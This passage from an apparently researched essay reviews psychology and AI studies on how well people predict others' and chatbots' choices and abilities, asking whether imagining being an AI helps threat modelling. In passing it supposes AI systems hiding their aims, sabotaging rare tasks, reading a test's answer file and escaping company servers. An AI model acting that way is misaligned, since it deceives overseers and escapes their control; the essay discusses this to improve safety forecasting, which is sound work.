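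Real couples can resemble Anna and Ben. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which husbands and wives would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed these were identical to their own. In most of their own experiments with partners and acquaintances, Eyal and colleagues told one group to base its predictions on its own answers. Its predictions were more egocentric, as one would expect, but not significantly less accurate.

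### Starting from your own view and stopping early

In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (2004), Epley, Keysar and colleagues propose a mechanism for egocentrism. They argue that people start from their own view, adjust it in steps for differences between themselves and the other person, and stop at the first answer that seems plausible. Because they approach the plausible answers from their own side, they tend to stop too close to their own view.

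One of their five studies was a taste test. The researchers stopped 61 students outside a dining hall at the University of British Columbia, told them which of two cups held Coke and which held Pepsi, and let them taste both. About four in five believed they could taste the difference. The students then estimated how many of their peers would identify the drinks correctly without being told which was which. In an earlier trial, exactly half of such tasters had done so, the rate expected from guessing. The students' average estimate was 65%. They understood that tasters who hadn't been told would find it harder, but didn't allow for this enough. A second group, offered a chance to win a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate, averaged 54%.

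Another of the studies tested where people stop adjusting away from their own view. Participants learned whether the writer of an ambiguous email was sincere or sarcastic, then estimated what percentage of readers who didn't know this would think it sincere. Some gave a single estimate and others gave a range of plausible values. When the writer was sarcastic, the average range was 59% to 73% and the average single estimate was 61%. When the writer was sincere, the average range was 64% to 78% and the average single estimate was 78%. In both cases, the average single estimate was at or near the end of the range closest to what the participants knew.

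A researcher who imagines being an AI under test is in much the same position as the student who knows which cup holds the Coke, because the researcher knows about the test and the AI may not. Even a researcher who remembers this may not allow for it enough, and so may expect the AI to be more suspicious than its evidence supports.

More effort reduces this error. The prize improved the taste estimates, and in a study with sarcastic phone messages, people told to take their time showed no significant egocentric bias. But in both cases it is obvious which way to adjust, because the other person lacks a piece of information. When Ben's taste in films differs from Anna's in some unknown direction, she can't find out which way to adjust by trying harder.

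Epley and colleagues also doubt that people always start from their own perspective. They suggest that when people imagine the views of someone from a radically different group, their own view may seem irrelevant and a stereotype may come to mind more easily. Some people may think of AI this way. If so, they could start by imagining a film villain, and adjusting away from their own views would not correct this.

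### Asking instead of imagining

For their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as that they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked, while others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, then made their predictions in a separate room.

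| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed they had right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing in particular | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined a day as the partner | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The authors call this the difference between taking someone's perspective and getting it. Hearing a partner's answer unsurprisingly helped people predict it, although they still had to turn a spoken opinion into a number. More surprisingly, the predictors barely noticed the advantage. Those who had heard their partner's opinions on every statement were about as confident as those who had only imagined a day in their partner's life, and every group greatly overestimated how well it had done.

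Asking about half the statements improved predictions only for that half. The statements came from a survey whose designers had deliberately chosen unrelated items, so knowing someone's opinion about police powers did not help predict their opinion about Paris. Learning another mind's answer to one question helps predict its answer to a second only if the questions are related.

### Predicting decisions in conflicts

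Predicting how people will act in a conflict is closer to threat modelling than recognising a fake smile is, because each side in a conflict has something at stake and chooses its moves in response to the other.

Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, used nine real conflicts to test the advice to stand in the other side's shoes. In what they call role thinking, a person works alone and predicts a party's decision by thinking about how that party sees the situation. The 103 students of organisational behaviour made 107 forecasts and were right 33% of the time. The 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they count as experts, made 101 forecasts and were right 31% of the time. Picking answers at random would have been right 28% of the time.

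In the comparison method, simulated interaction, people also take on the parties' roles, but they meet and act out the conflict together. The group's decision is the forecast. Groups of students who did this for the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time.

One of the eight conflicts in an earlier comparison, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005), was a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun to fill the reservoir, which cut the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries massed troops on the border, Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and Saudi Arabia called the two sides together. Participants read a description with the names changed and chose the outcome they thought most likely from a short list. The correct option was that Syria would agree to release more water. 51% of students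 using their own judgement got this right, compared with 75% of game theorists (specialists in the mathematics of strategic choice) and 90% of groups that acted out the dispute.

This was one of the easier cases. In a harder one, Dutch artists occupied a museum to demand financial support from the government, and the government gave in. Only one of 17 game theorists and 5% of the students using their own judgement predicted this. Acting out the dispute led to the right answer 29% of the time, which is poor but better than the 17% expected from guessing among six options.

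Green's results also differed from what people expected. Before giving talks on the subject, he and Armstrong asked 77 people, most of them academics, students or professionals with an interest in conflict, how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for simulated interaction and 30% for students' unaided judgement. The actual accuracy rates over the eight conflicts were 31%, 62% and 31%.

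### How solid the conflict results are

Chance alone could produce the small gap between role thinking and guessing. Treating the 208 forecasts as independent gives a plausible range of about 26% to 38% for the true accuracy of role thinking. That range allows for a modest benefit but excludes accuracy near 60%. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the forecasts concern the same few conflicts.

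The researchers also chose the conflicts themselves. Armstrong (2001) warns in *Role Playing* that people who study past events may pick interesting ones whose outcomes would surprise experts, and his own data suggest that this happened. Across five early cases, forecasters who relied on their opinions were right 16% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one case, only 3% chose the correct answer out of three, which was that a supermarket chain would accept a manufacturer's odd scheme for selling appliances to its customers. Forecasters probably did worse than chance because the cases had unusual endings. Any method that relies on a sense of what is normal will do badly on such cases, so role thinking may do better on a fairer sample.

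Green tried to check whether this selection explains the advantage of simulated interaction. He split his eight conflicts into the four that game theorists found easier and the four they found harder. Simulated interaction had 49% less error than the game theorists in the first group and 45% less in the second, so its advantage doesn't seem to come only from hard cases. With only four conflicts in each group, this is weak evidence.

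The scoring also has weaknesses. For six of the eight conflicts, Green compiled the list of options after the dispute ended. He asked five people to compare the options with what had happened, and most of them thought that no option completely matched the outcome in three conflicts, including the water dispute. He therefore had them rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. Simulated interaction averaged 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1, which puts the methods in the same order as before.

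The figures for the game theorists vary across this research, depending on which conflicts the authors count.

| Conflicts counted | Guessing | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Acting it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six, in Green's 2002 study | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |
| The same, without the Panalba case | 28% | 27% | 28% | 61% |
| Those five and three new ones, in 2005 | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

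Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, first concluded that game theorists beat unaided judgement. But this depended on a single case, in which the board of the drug company Upjohn had to decide what to do about Panalba, a drug that regulators wanted off the market. The company fought to keep selling it, as 84% of the game theorists predicted. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, leaves the case out because the board decides without meeting any opponent, and the game theorists' advantage disappears. Removing this one conflict changes the game theorists' result by nine points, so that result is imprecise, while the figure for acting the conflicts out hardly changes.

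In 2005 Green wrote that, apart from his own work and Armstrong's, he could find no research comparing the accuracy of such methods. The evidence that simulated interaction doubles accuracy therefore comes largely from one small group of researchers. The finding that imagining alone adds little is better supported, since Eyal and colleagues reached it separately, with different tasks and many more participants.

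An older experiment by Armstrong suggests that predictions improve when people in opposing roles have to respond to each other, and that knowing and discussing the roles isn't enough. He gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for the supermarket and museum cases and had them discuss the situation from the decision makers' point of view before predicting the outcome. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the role descriptions.

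### When "what would I do?" points the wrong way

The Panalba case is a poor test of bargaining, but it comes close to the question people try to answer in this exercise. When Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do themselves, without assigning them a role, 2% chose to keep marketing the drug and fight the ban. When 83 groups played the company's board, 76% chose this, as the real company did. In a 1991 study by Brief and colleagues that Armstrong cites, 44 people played board members but voted alone, without attending the meeting, and 39% of them voted to withdraw the drug. None of the groups that met as boards in that study withdrew it.

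Armstrong invented some details to make the case more extreme, so the percentages don't measure how often real boards behave this way. But the contrast is large, and it shows how someone can answer "what would I do?" honestly and still be wrong about what people in that position do, because they leave out the pressure of the role and of the other people in the room.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments produced a similar gap between predicted and actual behavior. An experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. A group of 14 psychology students predicted that 1% would obey to the end, and 65% did. When the researcher Mixon later had 30 people act out the participant's part, 80% obeyed, which was too high but much closer to the actual rate than the students' prediction.

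People who imagine an adversary can be too charitable, as in these examples, but they can also be too suspicious. In a series of competitive negotiations that Epley and two colleagues ran in 2006, people who took their opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be, compared with people who didn't. So there is no standard correction, such as assuming that the real agent will be somewhat worse, or somewhat better, than the imagined one.

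### What carries over to an AI

These results are discouraging for estimating how likely an AI is to choose a particular plan. Imagining did not reliably improve predictions about strangers, spouses or parties to a dispute, all of whom were human. With an AI, the person also doesn't know how often the two of them would choose alike (the *a* in Anna's case), so they can't tell whether to trust their own reaction or move away from it. A strong feeling that "of course it would do that" isn't much of a guide either, because confidence was only weakly related to accuracy among people who had known each other for years.

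The experiments measure how much deliberate effort adds to reading other people's minds, a skill people already use all day. Controls read about 19 of 24 faces correctly, where guessing would give 6, without being told to imagine being someone else. The results therefore can't show that simulating other minds is useless. An engineer may not have this habit with software, and without a prompt may never consider what a model could do with the access it has.

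Eyal and colleagues suggest that taking citizens' perspective might lead a politician to use what he already knows about their views, even if it teaches him nothing new. In the same way, asking "what would I do if I were the AI?" might remind an engineer that the model can open the file containing the test's answers. This is useful for finding threats, even if the engineer can't predict whether the model will open the file.

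The conflict studies don't measure how well people find threats either, because the participants chose from a printed list. In seven of Green's eight conflicts, at least one game theorist picked the decision the parties made, while the most popular choice was right in only three. The forecasts included the right decision so often mainly because there was a list to choose from. If 17 people guess at random among six options, at least one will pick the right option about 95% of the time. A person imagining a future AI has to think of the options first, and none of these experiments tested that.

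The two methods that did work are also harder to use on an AI. The couples had little reason to lie about whether they would enjoy a year in Paris, but an AI that was hiding its aims would have strong reason to mislead whoever asked. Students can probably act out a conflict well as union negotiators because an insulting offer annoys them much as it would annoy a real union. Professional war games also have human players. A student playing an AI will feel the same annoyance, whether or not the AI would.

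## Experiments on predicting what an AI will do

An experimenter can test people's predictions about an existing chatbot by asking it the same question thousands of times and comparing the predictions with its average answer. Most experiments so far have used tasks involving small sums of money or exam questions. These are very different from planning a takeover, but researchers can score the answers.

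### Three hundred people and GPT-4o

The most directly relevant experiment is in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026). In January 2025 the researchers recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants first made their own choices in nine economic problems with real money at stake. They decided how much to bet, how much extra they wanted for waiting another month to be paid, how much to give to a stranger, and what to do in two games against other participants.

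Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen in the same nine problems and in a tenth that was new to them. They could read the chatbot's instructions, which told it to decide on behalf of a busy user. The chatbot was OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, but the researchers didn't tell participants which model it was. Participants earned ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average choice.

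| Problem | People's own average | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet from 100 tokens (35% chance of getting back three times the bet) | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Bet from 200 tokens (50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet) | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days that beats 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Gift to a stranger from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 |
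| The same, but the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the guessing game, everyone picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 should pick about 33, someone who expects others to reason that way should pick a lower number, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero.

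In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's own average than to GPT-4o's. No simple rule about the AI's character would have corrected this. Assuming that GPT-4o was kinder than people, or more ruthless, would have improved some predictions and worsened others, because it gave strangers nearly twice as much as people did but cooperated far less often.

### Separating the two kinds of projection

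He and colleagues describe these predictions with a formula:

predicted AI choice = ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (human average) + r × (AI's choice − human average)

The parameter ρ (rho) measures self-projection. If ρ is 0, a person's own preferences have no effect on the prediction, and if it is 1, they replace the human average entirely. The parameter r is the share of the real difference between the AI and people that the person expects, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it), so a low r means strong anthropomorphic projection. A correct prediction requires a ρ of 0 and an r of 1.

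Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that the average person would choose 50 in some problem, the AI chooses 80, and you would choose 30. With ρ at 0.4 and r at 0.2, you predict

0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 12 + 30 + 6 = 48

Someone who would choose 70 predicts 64 by the same formula. The average of these two predictions is 56, which is 24 short of the AI's choice. Because the two people's own choices average 50, pooling their predictions cancels out the self-projection but not the anthropomorphic projection, which they share. A group of people who each imagine being the AI could therefore agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction. If they are also similar to one another, for example all unusually ambitious, their self-projection won't cancel out either.

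Answering "what would I do if I were the AI?" as literally as possible means setting ρ to 1 and r to 0, which gives a prediction of 30 in this example. A person who would choose 90 would predict much more accurately with the same method, but only because they happen to differ from most people in the same direction as the AI.

In the experiment, r was between 0.08 and 0.20. For the simplest gift, people and GPT-4o were 22 tokens apart, and the average prediction covered only about a fifth of that distance. The figure for the first bet, 0.15, overstates how well the participants predicted, because He and colleagues calculate r from distances without regard to direction. GPT-4o bet less than people did, but the average prediction was that it would bet more. If direction were included, r would be about −0.2.

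Estimates of ρ ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, and only in the prisoner's dilemma did ρ fall below about 0.35. Someone who gave the stranger 10 tokens more than average typically predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 tokens more than others predicted. Since all 300 people were predicting the same number, this pattern can't reflect anything they knew about GPT-4o. But differences in people's own choices explained only 8% to 25% of the variation in their predictions.

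The tenth problem, a gift from 200 tokens, tests whether participants were just repeating their earlier answers, because nobody had answered it for themselves. People who had been generous in the other gift problems again predicted a generous AI, while the size of their bets was much more weakly related to their predictions. Participants therefore seem to have projected a trait, generosity, onto the AI and not just repeated a number they remembered.

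### Why using AI didn't help

People who used AI at least two days a week predicted about as accurately as everyone else, and so did people who paid for a subscription. He and colleagues found no good evidence that either group projected less. Ordinary use may teach people little about such choices, since few users see a chatbot place a bet. People may also learn too slowly from what they see. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires.

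The 33 people who copied text from the page during He and colleagues' experiment made errors about 15% smaller. Some of them may have pasted the problems into a chatbot. If so, they gained their advantage the same way as the couples who asked their partners questions before predicting their answers.

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new people, who predicted the choices of other participants instead of an AI's. Self-projection was about as strong as before. Averaged over the nine problems, ρ for predictions about the AI was 0.87 times ρ for predictions about people. But the predictions about people were much more accurate. People gave the stranger an average of 20 tokens out of 100, and the average prediction was 24. The cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma was 55%, and the predicted rate was 56%.

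He and colleagues give this comparison little weight because the two groups took part eight months apart and differed in age, but it does fit their formula. When the target is a group of people, the AI's deviation drops out and the human average is the right answer, so individual self-projection largely cancels out in the average prediction. People can get good results when they use self-projection to predict a group of people, which may be why they also trust it to predict an AI.

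### Which AI?

He and colleagues also gave the problems to three other models, and the models differed from each other more than people's average predictions differed from any sensible guess. Out of 100 tokens, GPT-4o gave away 49, GPT-4o-mini 31, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 89, and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 10%, 93%, 0% and 50% of the time, respectively. The models had to answer the dilemma with a single letter, so those rates may partly reflect a tendency to produce one letter over the other.

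In 5 of the 27 comparisons with these other models, the average prediction was closer to the model's choice than to people's own choices. For the simplest gift, the prediction of 32 tokens was almost exactly right for GPT-4o-mini. But the participants had no special insight into GPT-4o-mini, which happened to give about as much as people do. What "the AI" would do depends on which model it is, and in early 2025 the question had four very different answers.

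Underestimating how much an AI differs from people can also lead someone to trust it too much. He and colleagues analyse a user who can let an AI decide, study the problem, which takes effort, or make a default choice without studying it. Suppose that studying takes too much effort, that the default choice typically misses the ideal by 5 points, and that the AI's choice misses it by 13. A user with an r of 0.4 believes that the AI misses by only 5.2, so the user prefers the default. If the company then improves the AI so that it misses by 12, the user believes that it misses by 4.8 and lets it decide. The improvement therefore leaves the user worse off, with a miss of 12 instead of 5.

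### Expecting human patterns of ability

Someone who imagines being an AI also has to decide what it can do, and here too people rely on what they know about humans. They tend to assume that if an AI can do something hard, it can also do things people find easier.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this by giving 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests to adults recruited online and to the 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right, more than the average person, but a problem's difficulty for people was almost unrelated to whether ChatGPT could solve it. ChatGPT failed around a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

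Another 911 people predicted ChatGPT's success on these problems, and 222 predicted the success of a randomly chosen person. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They recognised that ChatGPT was different, but the best adjustment to its estimate for how hard people found a problem would have been close to zero.

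Dreyfuss and Raux describe this with a formula much like He and colleagues':

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (true difficulty for the AI)

Here λ (lambda) is the degree of projection. If people otherwise judged the AI and other people the same way, the slopes of 3.2 and 6.5 would imply a λ of about one half. Projection also affects how people learn from an AI's mistakes. Participants lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more when it failed a problem that people find easy, because such a mistake by a person would suggest low general ability. An analyst who sees a model make a silly spelling mistake may therefore rule out a threat that requires skilled programming, although the mistake is poor evidence of how well the model can program.

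In a smaller experiment, presenting the AI as less human reduced the error. The 117 participants repeatedly assigned tasks to either a human or an AI, and saw each time whether their pick had succeeded. The human was better at the easy tasks (78% against 66%) and the AI was much better at the hard ones (66% against 23%). Some participants saw an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, while others saw a "black box". At the end, 34% of those who saw the humanlike version gave all the tasks to the AI, compared with 15% of those who saw the black box. The share who divided the tasks correctly was 55% with the humanlike version and 73% with the black box. With fewer than 60 people in each group, the size of this effect is uncertain. But it suggests that describing a system without a name or a personality is an easy precaution for anyone estimating what it can do.

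Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect among parents who saw real mistakes by a parenting-advice chatbot. If someone asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat doesn't help, and neither does one about baby food, but only the first looks like a mistake a person might make. Of the parents who saw the less humanlike kind of mistake, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more humanlike kind. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, and most of the chatbot's answers were good.

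*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covers a much wider range of tasks, with 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants kept their estimate. The revisions they did make followed patterns regular enough for a small language model to learn.

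Vafa and colleagues used that small model to simulate people's expectations and compared them with the performance of eight language models. Expectations matched GPT-4's performance best when mistakes in either direction counted equally. But when relying on a wrong answer counted as far worse than missing a right one, GPT-4 came last by a small margin, because its successes made people confident about questions it then got wrong. In an example with Llama 2, people saw it work out an economic quantity correctly and became more confident that it could do a sum, but it got the sum wrong.

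Vafa and colleagues also ran a small comparison with answers from 15 human test-takers, using chemistry questions and logic puzzles. When participants were confident that a person would answer correctly, they were usually right. Their confidence was less reliable when the answers came from language models, even though the questions were the same and participants were not told which answers came from a machine. An older experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), likewise found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and still expect this after seeing evidence against it.

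### When people expect a perfect reasoner

People sometimes treat an AI differently from a human. Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a game in groups of three in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess (*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, 2025). The students chose 29 on average against two other students and 23 against two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. The share choosing zero was 4% against students and 15% against the chatbots.

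Of the 11 students who chose zero against the chatbots, six explained that a chatbot could reason its way to zero, and four expected the chatbots to cooperate. Both chatbots had actually chosen 50, about the least sophisticated choice available. The students seem to have relied on a stereotype of machines as rational, as Epley and colleagues suggested people might when another mind seems very unlike their own. The evidence is not strong, because every student played against people first and may have learned from it. The difference in average choices was also no longer statistically significant without the session that began with the three-player game.

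The students could not learn from their mistake by losing, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. Even a student who chose zero because they thought the chatbots were brilliant won the prize.

Less than a year later, he and colleagues used the same game with larger groups, and their participants made the opposite mistake. They expected the AI to choose 49, as a typical person would, but GPT-4o chose 24. In each study, the participants' expectation was closer to what the other study's AI chose than to what their own AI chose. Someone imagining an AI may therefore make it too human or too rational.

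### What a model's own answers add

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that participants predicted a model's answers more accurately after reading its explanation of its answer to a similar question. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with the model's answer, then predicted how the model would answer a slightly different question. If the original was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, for example, the new one might ask about a sports car. Participants had to predict the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

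This worked even though such explanations may not describe how a model reaches its answers. An explanation can reveal which facts a model will use, and that is often enough to predict its answer to a closely related question. It would help less with a question about something else, just as seeing partners' answers to one half of a survey didn't help people predict their answers to the other half.

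Familiarity can also make people overconfident. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped design AI agents that would express their preferences, and most came to feel that their agents represented them well. An independent check found mixed results. The agents matched people best on matters where people agreed with each other, and worst where they differed. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between an agent that learned from their past choices and one that followed their written instructions. Most picked the one they expected to match them at least as well as the other, but they were often wrong about which was better or by how much.

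### From volunteers to threat modellers

None of these experiments told participants to imagine being the AI. Participants in He and colleagues' study projected their own preferences without that prompt, so a threat modeller is likely to do so too. Asking "what would I do?" might make this worse by drawing attention to one's own preferences. It might also help a little by reminding people that the AI doesn't know what they know, as it did in the violin puzzle. An experimenter could test this by telling half the participants in such a study to imagine being the AI.

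The choices were also ordinary, and the chatbots had no reason to mislead anyone about them. He and colleagues asked for GPT-4o's average choice, but someone looking for threats often cares about a model's very rare behaviour. If a model sabotages one task in 100,000 and companies give it a million tasks a day, it sabotages ten a day, and someone who perfectly predicted its average behaviour would miss all of them.

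GPT-4o dates from 2024, and He and colleagues had it state its choice without reasoning first. Today's agents reason at length and act over many steps, so readers can't assume that the r of 0.08 to 0.20 applies to them. He and colleagues expect r to change as models do, but they think self-projection will last longer because people with different preferences will still be predicting the same AI.

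Most participants were also members of the public, who know far less than AI developers about how training shapes a model. But *Position* (2024), a critique of claims about human-level AI, argues that experts are prone to anthropomorphism too. The little direct evidence on how well experts predict AI behaviour is discouraging. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), researchers predicted the results of six AI safety experiments poorly, even though the person running each experiment was among its forecasters. Researchers also failed to foresee emergent misalignment, in which, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) notes, training data that looks harmless or only narrowly bad can lead to broad misbehaviour.

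## Experiments on how imagining an event changes its judged probability

After planning how an AI could escape from a company's servers, a person may think an escape is more likely than they did before. Part of this change may be reasonable if, for example, they found an unguarded route that they didn't know about. But since the 1970s, psychologists have reported that people also judge an event more likely after imagining it merely at an experimenter's request.

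### Judging by what comes to mind

The usual explanation comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1973), who proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Someone might estimate the local divorce rate by thinking of divorced acquaintances, or a politician's chance of losing an election by thinking of ways the politician could lose votes. This shortcut, the availability heuristic, often works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads people when examples are easy to think of for some other reason.

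In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 152 people judged whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that start with K come to mind much more easily than words with K in third place, such as "make".

Many Labs 3, a large replication project, found the same bias in about 2,900 people (*d* = 0.50), according to the *Availability* entry in FORRT's database of replications. The result is solid, but it could have another cause. Tversky and Kahneman picked their letters from the eight consonants that are more common in third place than in first. Most consonants are more common in first place, so a person who applied that rule to every letter would also get all five wrong.

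Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems unique and people have no past examples to recall, they invent stories that lead to it, and think the event likely if a story comes easily or is especially compelling. They also suggested that people consider only simple stories, and that one compelling story makes others harder to think of. They presented these ideas as speculation, but later researchers tested some of them.

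### Imagining on instruction

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought he was more likely to win than the other students did. Carter did win, but the students who had imagined it had no better information than the rest, since Carroll had chosen which candidate they imagined.

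In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the last championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason game. But the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ in the same way. In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined outcome made much the same predictions as those who only imagined it.

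Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine winning a contest or getting arrested for a crime, and in each case people came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers also visited homeowners and asked some to imagine themselves enjoying cable television, while giving others only information about it. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the second. This doesn't show a change in judged probability, since people who imagined having cable may just have decided that they would like it.

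In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) described a made-up disease to students. Some were given symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others were given symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them, while those who tried to imagine the hard symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. If this holds for other dangers, trying and failing to picture a threat can reassure people for no good reason.

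Availability may not fully explain the effect. Koehler, who reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), argued that people who imagine a possibility temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits what they know, neglecting the alternatives while they do so. Someone who asks "What would I do if I were the AI?" has to assume that the imagined AI exists, then drop that assumption before estimating the risk.

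Knowing that an assumption is false or arbitrary doesn't seem to stop it from affecting people's judgment. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe a 1977 experiment in which people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical but still judged it more likely after explaining it. In their own experiments, Hirt and Markman found that the effect shrinks when people also explain a second plausible outcome.

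### Imagining the same thing again

People who work on AI risk often go over the same scenario many times. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) studied such repetition with 30 students. Each student listed familiar people, places and objects, which a computer combined at random. The student then had 12.5 seconds to imagine a future event involving each combination, such as a particular cousin, a baseball stadium and a phone. Some events had to be pleasant, some unpleasant and some neutral. The next day, students imagined half of the events three more times. They then imagined every event once more and rated its plausibility from 1 to 5.

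| Kind of event | Plausibility when imagined once that day | Plausibility when imagined four times that day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

Repeatedly imagining pleasant and unpleasant events made them seem more plausible, while the small rise for neutral events could be due to chance. The students were told not to add details, but they still rated the repeated events as more detailed. Those whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report the largest increases in ease, detail and emotional arousal. With only 30 students, these correlations are imprecise, and they can't show which of the three, if any, made the events seem more plausible.

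In the experiment, repetition raised the plausibility of emotional events only to the level of neutral ones. The students may have been too sceptical of the emotional events at first, and nobody checked how many of the imagined events later took place. An AI takeover is an unpleasant event, so it might also seem more plausible each time a researcher imagines it, but the experiment doesn't show whether this would make the researcher's judgement less accurate.

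### How well the effect holds up

Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, found that imagining events had no effect on perceived risk. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Half of the 170 participants imagined experiencing effects of climate change themselves, such as driving on a flooded road. The others thought in general terms about how the frequency of floods and extreme temperatures might change. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated their personal risk from floods at 4.75 and the second at 4.89. Bø and Wolff had also found no effect in an earlier study of terrorism.

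This is weaker evidence against the effect than it looks. Bø and Wolff asked how risky it would be "if you experience more floods", which is about how bad floods are, not how likely they are. Both groups also thought about floods, and the group that imagined personal episodes reported only slightly more vivid thoughts. In a pilot study, the researchers did ask tourists about probability, and those who found an event easier to imagine also thought it more likely (a correlation of 0.44). But they may have found it easier to imagine because they already thought it likely.

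A related finding has weaker support. Psychologists asked people to list either a few or many examples of something, such as their own unhealthy habits. Listing many is harder, and people who struggled seemed to conclude that they had few such habits. By this logic, an analyst who struggles to list 20 ways an AI could escape would be less worried than one who easily lists three. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, could explain all 200 significant findings of this kind. The only preregistered replication at the time is consistent with that conclusion.

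This criticism is about listing examples, so it doesn't refute Carroll's result. But it does weaken the idea that the feeling of ease drives people's judgements, which Sherman and colleagues used to explain their own result. Psychologists also use "imagination inflation" for a different effect, in which people who imagine an event become more confident that it has already happened to them. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (2025) uses the term this way. Evidence for that effect is about memory, so it doesn't support claims about forecasts.

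Imagining an outcome probably makes it seem more likely in many settings, but these studies give no reliable figure for the size of the effect. An analyst can't use them to decide, for example, that a 30% estimate made after an imagining exercise should be lowered to 20%.

### When added detail makes a forecast seem likelier

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, because more things have to happen for it to come true. People often judge the more detailed scenario to be more probable. Rating a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

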